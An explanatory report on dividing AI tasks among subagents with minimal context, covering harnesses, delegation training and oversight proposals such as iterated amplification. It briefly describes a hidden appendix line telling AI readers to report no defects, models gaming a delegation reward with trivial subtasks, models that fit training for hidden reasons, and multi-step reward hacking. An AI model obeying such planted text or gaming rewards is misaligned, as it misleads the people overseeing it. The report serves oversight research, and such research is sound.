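# Dividing AI work among subagents with minimal context: human oversight, quality of results, and how long the approach can last

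## What is a subagent with minimal context?

A subagent is an instance of an AI model that another AI agent starts, with separate instructions, to do part of a task. It has minimal context when it receives only the information its part seems to need. Subagents can start further subagents, so one person's request may be spread over a dozen or more copies of the same model, most of which never receive the request itself. Developers use subagents mainly to get more work, or faster work, out of their models. Some AI safety researchers had earlier hoped that dividing work into small enough pieces would let people check the work of a very capable machine.

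The word "agent" has had many meanings. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison writes that language model agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools (such as a file reader or a calculator), runs any tool the model calls, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

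A model's context is the text it is given in each round: its instructions, the documents it has opened, and its own earlier steps. This text is what people mean when they talk about what an agent "sees". Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information, so one copy of a model has no information about another copy's work unless that work is included in its context.

### The bridge report

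Suppose an engineering firm writes a 300-page report concluding that an old road bridge is safe for another fifty years. An official at the road authority gives the report to an agent and asks whether the evidence in it supports that conclusion.

The agent opens the table of contents and the conclusion, and divides the question into four: the loads on the bridge (pages 1 to 75), the condition of the steel and concrete (76 to 150), the foundations (151 to 225), and the structural calculation that brings the rest together (226 to 300). It starts one subagent for each. Each of these divides its 75 pages into three and starts three subagents of its own. That makes 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 agents, and only the last twelve read the body of the report, 25 pages apiece. (Real reports do not divide so evenly.)

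A parent agent starts a subagent, writes its instructions and uses its answer. Each of the four agents in the middle is both a subagent of the first agent and a parent to three others. The whole structure is a task tree, and its depth is the number of levels below the original task, here two. Builders of such systems set limits partly because trees grow fast. If each of the twelve readers split its pages among three more agents, the total would go from 17 agents to 53. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, the default depth limit is three.

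For example, the foundations agent starts a subagent for pages 176 to 200, which deal with erosion of the river bed around the piers. The instruction might be, "Read these pages. The engineers claim that erosion will not endanger the piers within fifty years. Do the survey data support the claim? Answer in half a page and give a page number for every figure." The subagent opens the pages, recalculates the depth of erosion from the survey tables, finds that one table disagrees with the text, recalculates again, and writes its half page for the foundations agent. By then its context holds the instruction, 25 pages of the report and all its working, but not the other 275 pages or any information about what the other sixteen agents are doing.

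The subagent returns only the half page. *LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing the context of coding agents in which, as is usual, the parent receives a subagent's final answer but not its intermediate tool calls. So the foundations agent learns about the table that disagreed with the text only if its subagent chose to mention it.

| Who | What is in view | What goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 readers | One instruction, 25 pages, its own working | Half a page |
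| Each of the 4 middle agents | One instruction, three half-page answers, its own working | Half a page |
| The first agent | The official's question, the contents page and conclusion, four half-page answers, its own working | One page |
| The official | One page | A decision about the bridge |

The twelve readers condense 300 pages into six, the middle agents condense those six into two, and the first agent condenses those two into one. Whatever the official learns about the river bed has therefore been summarized three times, each time by an agent that had to judge what the next reader would want to know. She may be able to read the subagents' own records. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for example, keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. But she would have to open the files and read seventeen records, counting the first agent's own.

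*EffGen* defines the context that a subagent inherits as the subset of the parent's context relevant to the subtask, but the parent has to guess what is relevant before anyone has done the work. The erosion reader can probably do without the traffic figures, but the agent that checks the main girders, on pages 226 to 250, needs the weight of the lorries, which is on page 12, in another agent's share. If the parent leaves that figure out, the girder agent has to find it, assume it, or report that it is missing. Anthropic tells developers who build on its software that the prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it has to include any file path, error message or decision that the subagent needs.

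Not every subagent has minimal context. A subagent usually starts without the parent's history, but the parent can give it far more information than its part of the work requires, and the harness may add standing instructions for the whole project. Anthropic also offers "forks", which keep their intermediate work out of the parent's context, as other subagents do, but start with a copy of the entire conversation so far.

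### Two reasons for dividing the work

The first reason is performance, because models can take in a great deal of text but do not use all of it equally well. Willison, in *Subagents*, a guide chapter of March 2026, puts the usual upper limit at about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds that benchmarks frequently report better results below 200,000. The bridge report comes to about 200,000 tokens before the agent has done any work of its own, assuming 500 words a page and four tokens for every three words. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, calls it context pollution when logs, notes and other leftovers bury useful information, and context rot when performance falls as the context fills up.

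Long contexts also cost more, and the cost climbs faster than the length. The harness puts the earlier steps before the model again at each new step, so a page that the agent opens at the start stays in its context to the end. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, write this down as a sum. If step *i* adds an amount of text *c*(*xᵢ*), then a run of *T* steps carries a total of

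$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c(x_i).$$

With steps of equal size *c*, this equals *cT*(*T* − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A single agent that reads the bridge report five pages at a time takes 60 steps and carries 5 × 60 × 59 / 2 = 8,850 pages of earlier text over the run. A reader with 25 pages needs five steps and carries 50 pages, so the twelve readers together carry 600, and the short answers higher up add only a few more.

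That comparison overstates the tree's advantage because it assumes that no reader needs another reader's pages. Yuan and colleagues' formula for divided work includes a second term for text that one part has to fetch from another. Their proof that division does not raise the cost also assumes that the full course of the task is known beforehand and that the task is divided in the right places, and it does not account for methods that compress a long context. Still, it shows where the saving comes from. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this saving matters more than speed in long work, and that a subagent's value lies in what it keeps out of the parent's context.

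The other performance reason for dividing work is speed. Independent parts can run at the same time, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. If each reader needs four minutes, twelve readers take 48 minutes in sequence but only four in parallel. The levels of the tree do not overlap in the same way, because a parent must wait for answers before combining them, so a deeper tree means more rounds of waiting.

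The second reason is oversight. The official doesn't have time to reread 300 pages to see whether a one-page verdict is right, but she could check one half-page answer against the 25 pages behind it. Twelve engineers could check all twelve answers in a morning. The research idea behind this is factored cognition, which *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, describes as composing "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture. It is part of a wider search for scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided.

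The same tree might serve both reasons, but an arrangement can also succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose the first agent ignores the chapters and sorts the report into twelve bundles of passages by some pattern that suits the model. The answers come back quickly and the verdict is correct, but when the official opens the records, she cannot tell why these bundles, put together, should settle whether the bridge is safe. She can only trust the verdict or refuse it, because the division is not legible, meaning that a person cannot read and understand the parts and how they combine.

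In the reverse case, the work is split among the agents by chapter, and she can read every instruction and answer. Within minutes she sees that the girder agent assumed 40-tonne lorries, although the traffic chapter specifies 44-tonne ones, and she sends that part back. Her oversight worked, but the agent's work was poor. A single agent with all 300 pages in its context might have used the right figure the first time, giving her a better answer that was harder to check.

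*AGISF Week 4*, a written summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, makes a similar distinction. Its author doubts that people with ordinary knowledge could do any task if it were divided into small enough pieces, but expects division to be useful for verifying the output of a human-level system.

The two aims can also conflict. For performance, the parent should get only a short answer, but oversight requires that someone can see the working, because the table that disagreed with the text may be the most important thing in the branch. A harness can meet both aims by keeping the record outside the parent's context, although oversight still depends on someone reading it.

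### What counts as oversight, and what counts as good work

In this report, human oversight means that a person can understand what the agents did, detect errors or bad intent in it, and stop or correct the work.

To understand the work, the official must be able to say which agent checked what, on which pages, and how the first agent turned four answers into one. To detect errors, she or someone she has assigned must be able to notice a wrong figure. Bad intent is harder to detect, because whoever or whatever has it will try to make the answer look ordinary. It can also come from outside the model. A contractor who wants the bridge approved could hide a line in an appendix that tells any AI reader to report no defects, and a subagent might obey it and return a half page that mentions none. The third ability, to stop or correct the agents, takes little effort while they only read. If one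 of them could file the approval with the ministry, the official would need a chance to step in before it did.

This definition follows the recent literature on oversight fairly closely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and holds that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only watch does not meet the first. The last two concern the person more than the system, though tedious work, such as reading seventeen transcripts, can wear down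 anyone's attention.

The European Union's AI Act asks for much the same abilities in the people who oversee high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces, which a tidy one-page verdict on a bridge encourages.

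Output quality here means the correctness and coherence of the final result for a stated number of tokens. The verdict on the bridge report is correct if it rightly says whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion. It is coherent if its parts are consistent, so that the lorries in the load chapter weigh the same as the lorries on the girders. The number of tokens has to be stated because almost any method can look good when its token use is ignored. If seventeen agents do slightly better than one but use five times the tokens, the improvement may or may not be worth it. A fair comparison would consider what the single agent could have done with the same number of tokens. It would also count the tokens used by all seventeen agents, as Yuan and colleagues do when they report each score alongside the tokens used by every agent involved.

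Dividing work among agents with little context raises three questions. The first, about oversight, is whether people can still understand, check and correct the result, or only have more to read. The second, about quality, is which kinds of task this approach does better or worse than a single agent, and how much it costs. The third is how long the approach will last. If a later model can keep track of all 300 pages at once, much of the performance motive for dividing the work disappears, and with it the commercial reason for building the tree, but the official would still have no easy way to check her one page.

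## How do agents divide a task and delegate the parts?

In the bridge example, the first agent split the report by chapter because the contents page made that easy. The harness would have accepted any other division. An agent's choice depends partly on how it can start subagents and partly on what its developers have told it or trained it to do.

### One run from start to finish

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness in which the first agent never has the whole input in its context. The harness opens a Python session, a program that runs code as the agent writes it and keeps the results, and stores the input there as a variable, a named piece of data. The agent starts with only the variable's length, its opening lines and instructions for reading the rest. For the bridge report, the agent would have the official's question, the first few lines of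 the input, and a note that a variable called `context` holds about 900,000 characters.

The model writes code to read anything more. It might print the first 5,000 characters to get the contents page, then search for the heading of the foundations chapter. The harness runs the code and adds only a short excerpt of the output to the model's context, so even printing all 300 pages does not fill it.

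The agent then has to decide whether to delegate. If the official had asked how often the report mentions 44-tonne lorries, one line of code could have counted the phrase. But checking whether the survey data support the claim about erosion requires reading the pages. Zhang and colleagues observed this difference on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions depend on almost every line of a long document. A model that could call subagents had them label the lines one by one, while the same model without subagents resorted to keyword rules.

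The prompt also affects this decision. The prompt used for GPT-5 strongly encourages the model to call subagents. With that prompt, the open model Qwen3-Coder tried to delegate everything and made thousands of calls on basic tasks, so the researchers added a few lines telling the model to put about 200,000 characters into each call.

Next, the agent writes the instructions, and it does so in code. A simplified version for the bridge report might be:

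```python
notes = []
for share in shares:        # twelve shares of 25 pages each
    notes.append(llm_query("Does the evidence on these pages support "
                           "the claims made there?\n" + share))
verdict = llm_query("Given these findings, does the evidence support "
                    "the report's conclusion?\n" + "\n".join(notes))
```

The function `llm_query` sends text to another model instance and returns its answer. Each of the twelve subagents receives only a question and 25 pages.

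Because the model delegates through a loop, it writes the instruction only once, whether for twelve subagents or two thousand. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important feature of their design. In many earlier systems, the parent had to write out each call separately, so it could delegate only a few tasks. A person can also read the whole division in a few lines. But in a report on a bridge, for example, the traffic and foundations chapters get the same instruction, and the subagent that checks the girders still doesn't have the weight of the lorries.

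A parent can pass such figures on if it works out beforehand which subagents need them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long puzzles whose steps depend on one another. They wrote hints telling the parent to list the steps, note which earlier answers each one needs, and solve them in that order. Each subagent gets the exact wording of its step and the checked answers that step depends on, but never the whole puzzle. In the bridge example, the girder agent would get its question and a line giving the lorry weight as 44 tonnes.

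With these hints, GPT-5.2's score in this harness rose from 50.6% to 65.6%, and its score on the mathematics puzzles rose from 5.6% to 32.0%. So a good part of the system's success came from people telling the model how to divide the work. The method also suits puzzles better than it suits the bridge report, which doesn't state which figures each chapter takes from the others.

Subagents work differently in different systems. In the basic version of recursive language models, a subagent is a single model call without tools, so it lacks the loop that makes an agent. In the GPT-5 experiments, these calls went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. A second function, `rlm_query`, starts a child with its own Python session, where its share becomes a new variable that it can divide again. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a run as a stack of frames. The running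 model instance reads only the top frame and, after solving its part, returns only the answer to its parent.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), every subagent is a full agent. It has a planning step and can read, write and search files, run commands, search the web, and start subagents of its own, as its parent can. In one example, a document of 536,000 tokens has 1,772 entries that each need a judgement. The parent writes a script that starts one subagent per entry and runs them in parallel. For five entries or fewer, it uses ordinary tool calls instead. Larger jobs need the script because model providers limit how many tool calls fit into one turn.

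Each child agent works in an isolated workspace and cannot see its parent's context or its siblings' work. This prevents one agent's mistakes from spreading to its siblings. But if two siblings interpret the same table differently, neither can discover the disagreement. Only an agent above them can, and only if both mention the table in their answers.

The subagents' answers return to the parent in a compact form. In Lumer and colleagues' harness, each subagent writes a structured record to a file, a script combines the records, and the parent receives only the script's final printed output. In a recursive language model, the answers stay in variables, which the parent doesn't have to read. It can join twelve answers and return the result, even if the text is longer than any model's context. The official could then receive a document that no single agent has read in full.

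Merging by code works well when the answer is a count or a list, as it often is in Oolong. But in the bridge example, a script that counted eleven favourable findings and one unfavourable one, then reported the majority view, would approve a bridge with failing foundations. The last lines of the example therefore give the findings to a model to weigh. Models also make mistakes about the form of an answer, and Zhang and colleagues report that they sometimes return a plan as if it were the final result.

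A depth limit stops the tree from adding levels forever. In a recursive language model, a call to `rlm_query` at the limit becomes a plain `llm_query`, so the lowest subagent must answer in a single call. Lumer and colleagues set the limit at three by default, the same value as *EffGen*. Their system scored 81.36% on one version of Oolong, against 71.75% for an earlier coding agent with the same model. They did not vary the depth, so the result doesn't show what the lower levels add.

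Zhang and colleagues varied the depth limit from zero to three. On a task that involves comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5's score rose with every level, from 43.9 to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong fell from 48.0 to 26.0 when the limit went from one to two. They attribute the drop to coding errors that now occurred in the subagents as well. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many subagents run at each level, so 1,772 of them can all be one level below the parent. Zhang and colleagues name exploding costs from sub-calls as a problem for future work.

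### Who chooses the division

A developer can fix the division in advance, as in chain-of-agents, a workflow that *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. The harness splits a document into chunks and gives them to a row of workers. Each worker reads its chunk and the previous worker's summary, then passes on an updated summary. A final agent answers the question.

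Anyone can read this plan before the run, and it stays the same from one run to the next, even when the question changes. If twelve workers read the bridge report this way, the lorry weight on page 12 would reach the worker that checks the girders only if nine summaries in a row included it.

The model can also choose the division at run time, as it does in the two systems above. Under Lumer and colleagues' prompt, the parent should answer simple questions directly and otherwise decide how to divide the task, including how many subagents to use. Choosing at run time lets the agent fit the division to the question, but a person can't inspect the plan until the agent has made it.

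Developers still influence a division that they leave to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the first attempt at dividing a task mattered for the final score, even though models often recovered from a bad start. Worked examples in the prompt improved both the first attempt and the score, including examples that had nothing to do with the task. Models also sometimes fail to divide at all. Lumer and colleagues report that in a small number of runs, mostly on longer documents, the parent answered without starting any subagents. (Elsewhere they write that every run produced a spawning script, so it is unclear how often this happened.)

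Finally, developers can train a model to delegate. The simplest method is imitation. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder acted as the parent and scored above zero, then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to reproduce the parent's steps. They left out the subagents' steps, reasoning that answering a delegated question is much like answering any other and that the parent's job is the hard one to learn. Qwen3-8B's results in the harness improved by a median of 28% across four tasks.

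The training material included the larger model's behavior, errors and all. The larger model had misused the command for returning a final answer in 16% of its turns, and the researchers had to use a program to correct such mistakes before training.

Imitation mostly teaches a model ways of dividing a task that another model already uses, while reinforcement learning can produce new ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The definition of the reward therefore determines which divisions the model learns to prefer.

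### Kimi K2.5: training only the parent

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to teach its open model K2.5 to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement an agent swarm. The parent agent uses one tool to create a subagent, writing its name and a description of its role, and another to assign it a task. When the subagent finishes, the parent receives a single message. In one demonstration, a parent divided 24 hours of video game footage, in 32 files, among subagents and combined their findings into a web page.

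Only the parent learns during this training. The subagents run on earlier saved versions of the model, which the team keeps frozen because the final result says little about any one subagent. If the final answer is wrong, the team can't tell which of twenty subagents made the mistake, and some may have done poorly even if it is right. With frozen subagents, the parent can treat their answers as outside information, like search results, and training adjusts only the parent's own choices.

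The reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, *r*_perf, measures the success and quality of the final solution. The first, *r*_parallel, rewards the parent for starting subagents. The team added it to counter what it calls serial collapse, in which the parent does everything itself. But a parent could earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only *r*_perf counts.

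The team also limits the time a run may take, which it measures in critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each stage *t*, the parent takes some steps of its own and may start a group of subagents in parallel, and only the slowest subagent counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose the parent takes one step to start twelve readers, eleven of which need five steps each while the twelfth needs nine. The readers take 64 steps in total, but the stage counts as 1 + 9 = 10. Splitting the slow reader's share in two would lower the count, while adding a thirteenth reader with an easy share would not change it. The measure therefore favours balanced divisions and depends little on the total work the subagents do.

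The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Many required searching numerous sources or reading long documents, and a single agent could hardly finish these tasks within its limits. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% as a single agent. The single agent reached 74.9% when the harness discarded its old context each time it grew too long, so this cruder method achieved about four fifths of the gain. Subagents had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, K2.5 with subagents needed a third of the single agent's time to reach the lowest target score and less than a quarter to reach the highest.

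In the BrowseComp runs, the parent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so most of the searching could happen in contexts the parent never read.

### Recursive Agent Optimization: training every agent

*Kimi K2.5* describes a parent agent with one level of subagents. Gandhi and colleagues train trees of agents with several levels, and every agent in the tree learns. The same model fills every position, so it has to become good at both doing an assigned task and delegating parts of it.

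Each agent receives its own reward. If *s* is its success on its own task, between 0 and 1, and *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the successes of the *n* subagents that it started, then

$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

The second term is a bonus for delegating well, and *λ* sets its size. Suppose *λ* is 0.4, the agent succeeds at its own task, and two of its three subagents succeed. The reward is then 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. It would be 1.4 if all three subagents succeeded, and 1 if the agent did the whole job alone.

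The bonus uses the share of successful subagents because a count would reward agents for starting more subtasks. With a count, an agent that started ten trivial subtasks would receive 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5. When Gandhi and colleagues tried this, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy and unnecessary work. Training slowed down, and after 40 steps the success rate dropped sharply.

Using the share removes the incentive to start more and more subagents, but it doesn't distinguish hard subtasks from easy ones. An agent that delegates a single trivial subtask gets 1.4, more than the agent in the example with three subagents. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three main experiments, to get a model to start delegating. In the other two they set *λ* to zero, so each agent's reward depended only on its own task, and a parent gained from delegating only when doing so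 helped it succeed.

During training, the model makes eight attempts at each original task, and the method compares every agent's reward with the average reward of the first agents in the other seven attempts. It also gives each level of the tree the same total weight so that the many agents at the bottom don't dominate the training. In a tree like the bridge report's, with 1, 4 and 12 agents on its three levels, the first agent would have a weight of 5.67, each middle agent 1.42 and each reader 0.47.

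Both the separate rewards and the weighting helped. After 100 training steps on a crafting game, a model trained with both succeeded on 89% of test tasks, compared with 61% for a model trained without the weighting and with subagents sharing the first agent's reward.

In that game, TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make an item from raw materials by following recipes, and many ingredients have recipes of their own. Oolong-Real contains questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions. DeepDive contains web research questions in which each search depends on the result of the previous one. The main baseline in every case is the same model, trained by reinforcement learning to work as a single agent.

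| Task | What judges a subagent's success | Depth limit in training | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | An exact check by the game | 6 | 73% | 96% |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | An exact check by the game | 6 | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real (average score out of 1) | GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 24% | 40% |

The DeepDive test had only 50 questions, so the difference is eight correct answers. On the other two tests, Gandhi and colleagues also gave the single agent up to 25 attempts and counted the best one, which assumes a perfect judge picks it. The recursive agent still did better, scoring 96% against 87% on the crafting game and 0.320 against 0.291 on the transcripts. The fixed chain-of-agents workflow scored 0.203 on the transcripts.

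The model learned a way of dividing crafting tasks that still worked at greater depths than it had practised. All training tasks had recipes four to six levels deep, and the harness allowed at most six levels of subagents. In testing, recipes were up to nine levels deep, and the harness allowed up to twelve levels of subagents. The agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved 88% of the hard tasks.

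The crafting game is an unusually favourable setting for delegation, though. The recipes show how an item breaks down into parts, a tool gives the agent the number of crafting levels remaining, and the prompt highly recommends delegation. The subagents share one inventory, so every other agent can use a finished part immediately. A bridge report has none of these features. Gandhi and colleagues point out that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the original task, whereas real tasks often divide into different kinds of work, such as searching, building and checking.

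The trained agents didn't add levels of subagents needlessly. On Oolong-Real, almost all successful runs used a single level, which is enough for reading a transcript in chunks. For a while during training, the first agent printed the entire transcript into its own context and ran out of room, but it later returned to delegating chunks. In a separate experiment, where each question required finding one relevant email, recursive training helped at first, but the single agent eventually caught up.

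Speed depended on whether the parts could run at the same time. In the crafting game, agents started 83.9% of their subagents in parallel. On hard tasks there that both methods solved, the recursive agent was 2.5 times as fast. On DeepDive, agents started only 1.6% in parallel because each search could start only after the previous one finished, and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long.

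### What the rewards measure

K2.5's training rewards the parent for starting subagents, for completed subtasks and for a good final solution, within a limit on critical steps. Recursive Agent Optimization rewards each agent for its own success and, in one of the main experiments, for that of its subagents. Neither reward includes a term for whether a person can follow how the task was divided.

The previous section described two ways of dividing the bridge report, one by chapter and the other into twelve bundles that follow some pattern convenient for the model. If every agent succeeds, the formula with *λ* = 0.4 gives the first agent a reward of 1.4 with either division. If the bundles lead to the right verdict slightly more often, either training method will push the model towards them, even though the official has difficulty understanding them, because that difficulty doesn't affect the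 reward.

The result may still be legible, because the agents write their instructions in ordinary language or short programs, and in the crafting game each subtask is an item that anyone can look up in the recipes. Where GPT-5-mini judges the subagents, vague subtasks may also score worse, because the judge has to work out whether a subagent did what its parent asked for. But this judge is a model, and it scores one subtask at a time without measuring whether the subtasks together answer the original question. A parent could therefore earn a full bonus for twelve well-defined subtasks that leave out something essential.

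A developer could add a term for legibility, but someone would have to supply the scores. Gandhi and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of 16 tasks in every training step, or 12,800 trees over 100 steps. People could read only a small sample of them. A second model could score the rest, but developers would then have to check that people could follow the divisions it rated as clear.

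## Why might dividing the work keep people in charge?

Moonshot AI and Gandhi's team both start with a capable model and reward it for good results. Some AI safety researchers have proposed starting instead with a person whose judgement they trust, then asking how much help she can take from AI models while keeping control of the answer.

### A person who can consult copies of herself

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary machine that answers any question exactly as a particular person would if she could ask the same machine further questions. He called this recursive process HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

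Suppose the official with the bridge report has one hour and can write to copies of herself, whose answers arrive instantly. She asks one copy whether the foundations are sound. That copy also has an hour, and asks another copy whether the erosion survey supports what the report says. If she and every copy each ask four questions, each to a new copy, the tenth level has 4¹⁰ copies, or just over a million. At one hour each, the copies at that level alone do about 500 years of full-time work.

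Nobody can run HCH, but it defines what the official would conclude with enough time and help. It appeals to safety researchers because all the thinking in the tree is hers. Every copy wants what she wants and takes only steps she would take in its place.

The official working alone would be just as trustworthy but far too slow. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano has endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as building AI assistants that try only to help their operators and can still compete with AI built without that restriction.

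### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It needs a trusted overseer, H, and a model, X. Amplification means letting H answer a question with the help of several copies of X. Distillation means training X to give the same answer directly, without the help. The two steps then repeat:

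```text
X = an untrained model
repeat:
    take a question Q
    for i = 1 to k:
        Q_i = H's next subquestion, given Q and the answers so far
        A_i = X's answer to Q_i
    A = H's answer to Q, given A_1 ... A_k
    train X to produce A when it receives only Q
```

At first X answers at random and doesn't help H. But the official can answer the easiest questions alone, such as whether a table on page 180 agrees with the sentence below it, and X learns to answer those. She can then use X to check every table in the erosion chapter and decide whether the chapter is sound, and X learns to answer that question too. In each round, the official and her copies of X can do slightly more than X can do alone, which gives X something new to learn.

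Distillation keeps the computation manageable. With four subquestions per question, ten rounds of training would, if all went well, give X the abilities of the tree with a million copies at the bottom. Yet each training example uses only one level of division, because X's answers already reflect what it learned from the levels below. In the 2018 experiments, producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model.

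A person can't answer every training question, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This model produces most of the training examples, and H supplies enough real ones to keep the model accurate.

X learns what counts as a good answer from how H divides questions and weighs the results, not from an outside measure of success. When the official decides that a small risk of collapse matters more than a large saving, X is supposed to learn that priority along with the engineering.

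### The safety argument and its premises

The case for iterated amplification resembles a proof by induction, in which a claim holds at the start and each step carries it to the next. Call a system trustworthy if it tries to do what the overseer would want, even when she isn't checking. If *Xₙ* is the model after *n* rounds, the argument is

$$X_n \text{ trustworthy} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{H with copies of } X_n \text{ trustworthy} \;\Rightarrow\; X_{n+1} \text{ trustworthy}.$$

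The argument starts with a trustworthy overseer and a model too weak to have any aims. It assumes that hard tasks divide into easier ones, that a trustworthy overseer with trustworthy helpers makes a trustworthy team, and that distillation adds no new aims. If the last two assumptions hold in every round, the model stays trustworthy however capable it becomes.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the division can be quite inefficient, because a model can still learn from ten copies of itself that do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries of a human organisation. To compare two designs for a public transport system, the overseer might ask separately about their usefulness, costs and risks, and then divide each of those questions again.

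Some knowledge may not divide into small, separate tasks. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next problem partly because she has spent weeks on the earlier ones, and a copy with fifteen minutes and a short instruction lacks that practice. Researchers have tested how far division works with human workers. If tasks don't divide well, iterated amplification is mainly too weak to be useful, but it could produce a capable system that nobody should trust if either of the other two premises is false.

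A team can go wrong even when all its members are honest. Suppose the official asks some helpers for a thousand explanations of a crack in a girder, and others pick the most convincing one. A search that large may turn up an explanation that is convincing only because of a blind spot in her reasoning. Her helpers probably share that blind spot because they have learned from her. To be safe, the team has to be better at checking explanations than at finding persuasive ones.

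The premise about distillation is harder to defend, because training compares only answers. Christiano and colleagues discard the division into subquestions once training is over, and they expect X's procedure to differ from it. X may even solve as a whole problems that H could solve only in parts. They count this as an advantage, since working in separate parts can be very inefficient. But it also means the official can't use the tree of subquestions from training to see how X reasons. A model that gave the approved answers for different reasons would fit the training examples equally well.

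*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI (2020)* therefore combines this kind of training with intermittent oversight. Each time the training target changes, a person working with the current model examines the model in training. This makes distillation less risky, provided that the person and her helpers can recognise a bad aim in a model that may soon be as capable as the whole team.

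### How much each worker should see

The team's safety also depends on how much information each worker takes in at once. Researchers call this the bandwidth of oversight.

With low-bandwidth oversight, each worker sees so little that people could come close to listing and checking every possible input. If a worker receives one of 50 approved questions and two whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 50 × 100 × 100 = 500,000 possible inputs. A computer could run the worker on all of them, and people could look closely at any that produced a strange response. Adding one freely written 15-word sentence, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would multiply the number of inputs by 10⁶⁰.

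This restriction is meant to protect the worker. The bridge report might contain a hidden instruction to ignore defects, or an argument that looks honest but would mislead any reader. Two numbers leave hardly any room for either. This protection matters more as the models improve, since the overseer herself reads answers from helpers that may become better at persuading her than she is at resisting.

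The drawback is that workers can no longer use abilities that depend on seeing the whole. An experienced engineer might be able to tell from a photograph that a weld is bad without being able to explain how she knows. A low-bandwidth system would have to replace her judgment with explicit rules about small patches of the photograph, and might need an enormous tree of workers to apply them.

With high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer can look at a photograph or read a chapter and use everything she knows. But people can't check all her possible inputs in advance, so they can only test a sample and hope that no other input would mislead her.

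A subagent that reads 25 pages may have minimal context by a developer's standards, but its bandwidth is high by this measure because its inputs are far too varied to list. The strongest version of the low-bandwidth argument therefore doesn't apply to the bridge tree, or to the coding and research agents that people use today.

### Judging the steps as well as the result

Iterated amplification also changes what people judge. In outcome supervision, a model receives a reward for its final result, while in process supervision, an overseer judges each step. For the bridge report, a developer could reward the whole tree when its verdict matches an expert panel's, or have an engineer rate each instruction and half-page answer.

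Outcome supervision teaches a model whatever works, including methods that nobody understands. Process supervision is meant to keep it to steps that people would endorse. But judging each step isn't enough if the model can also benefit from how an early step affects later ones. For example, the agent that writes the instructions might learn to ask questions that make a poor answer look good.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of reward hacking, a model gets a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want by taking two or more steps that would not have been enough separately.

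In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action *aᵢ* in a situation *sᵢ* includes the rewards that the model expects later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here *γ* sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the sum and adds an approval term:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

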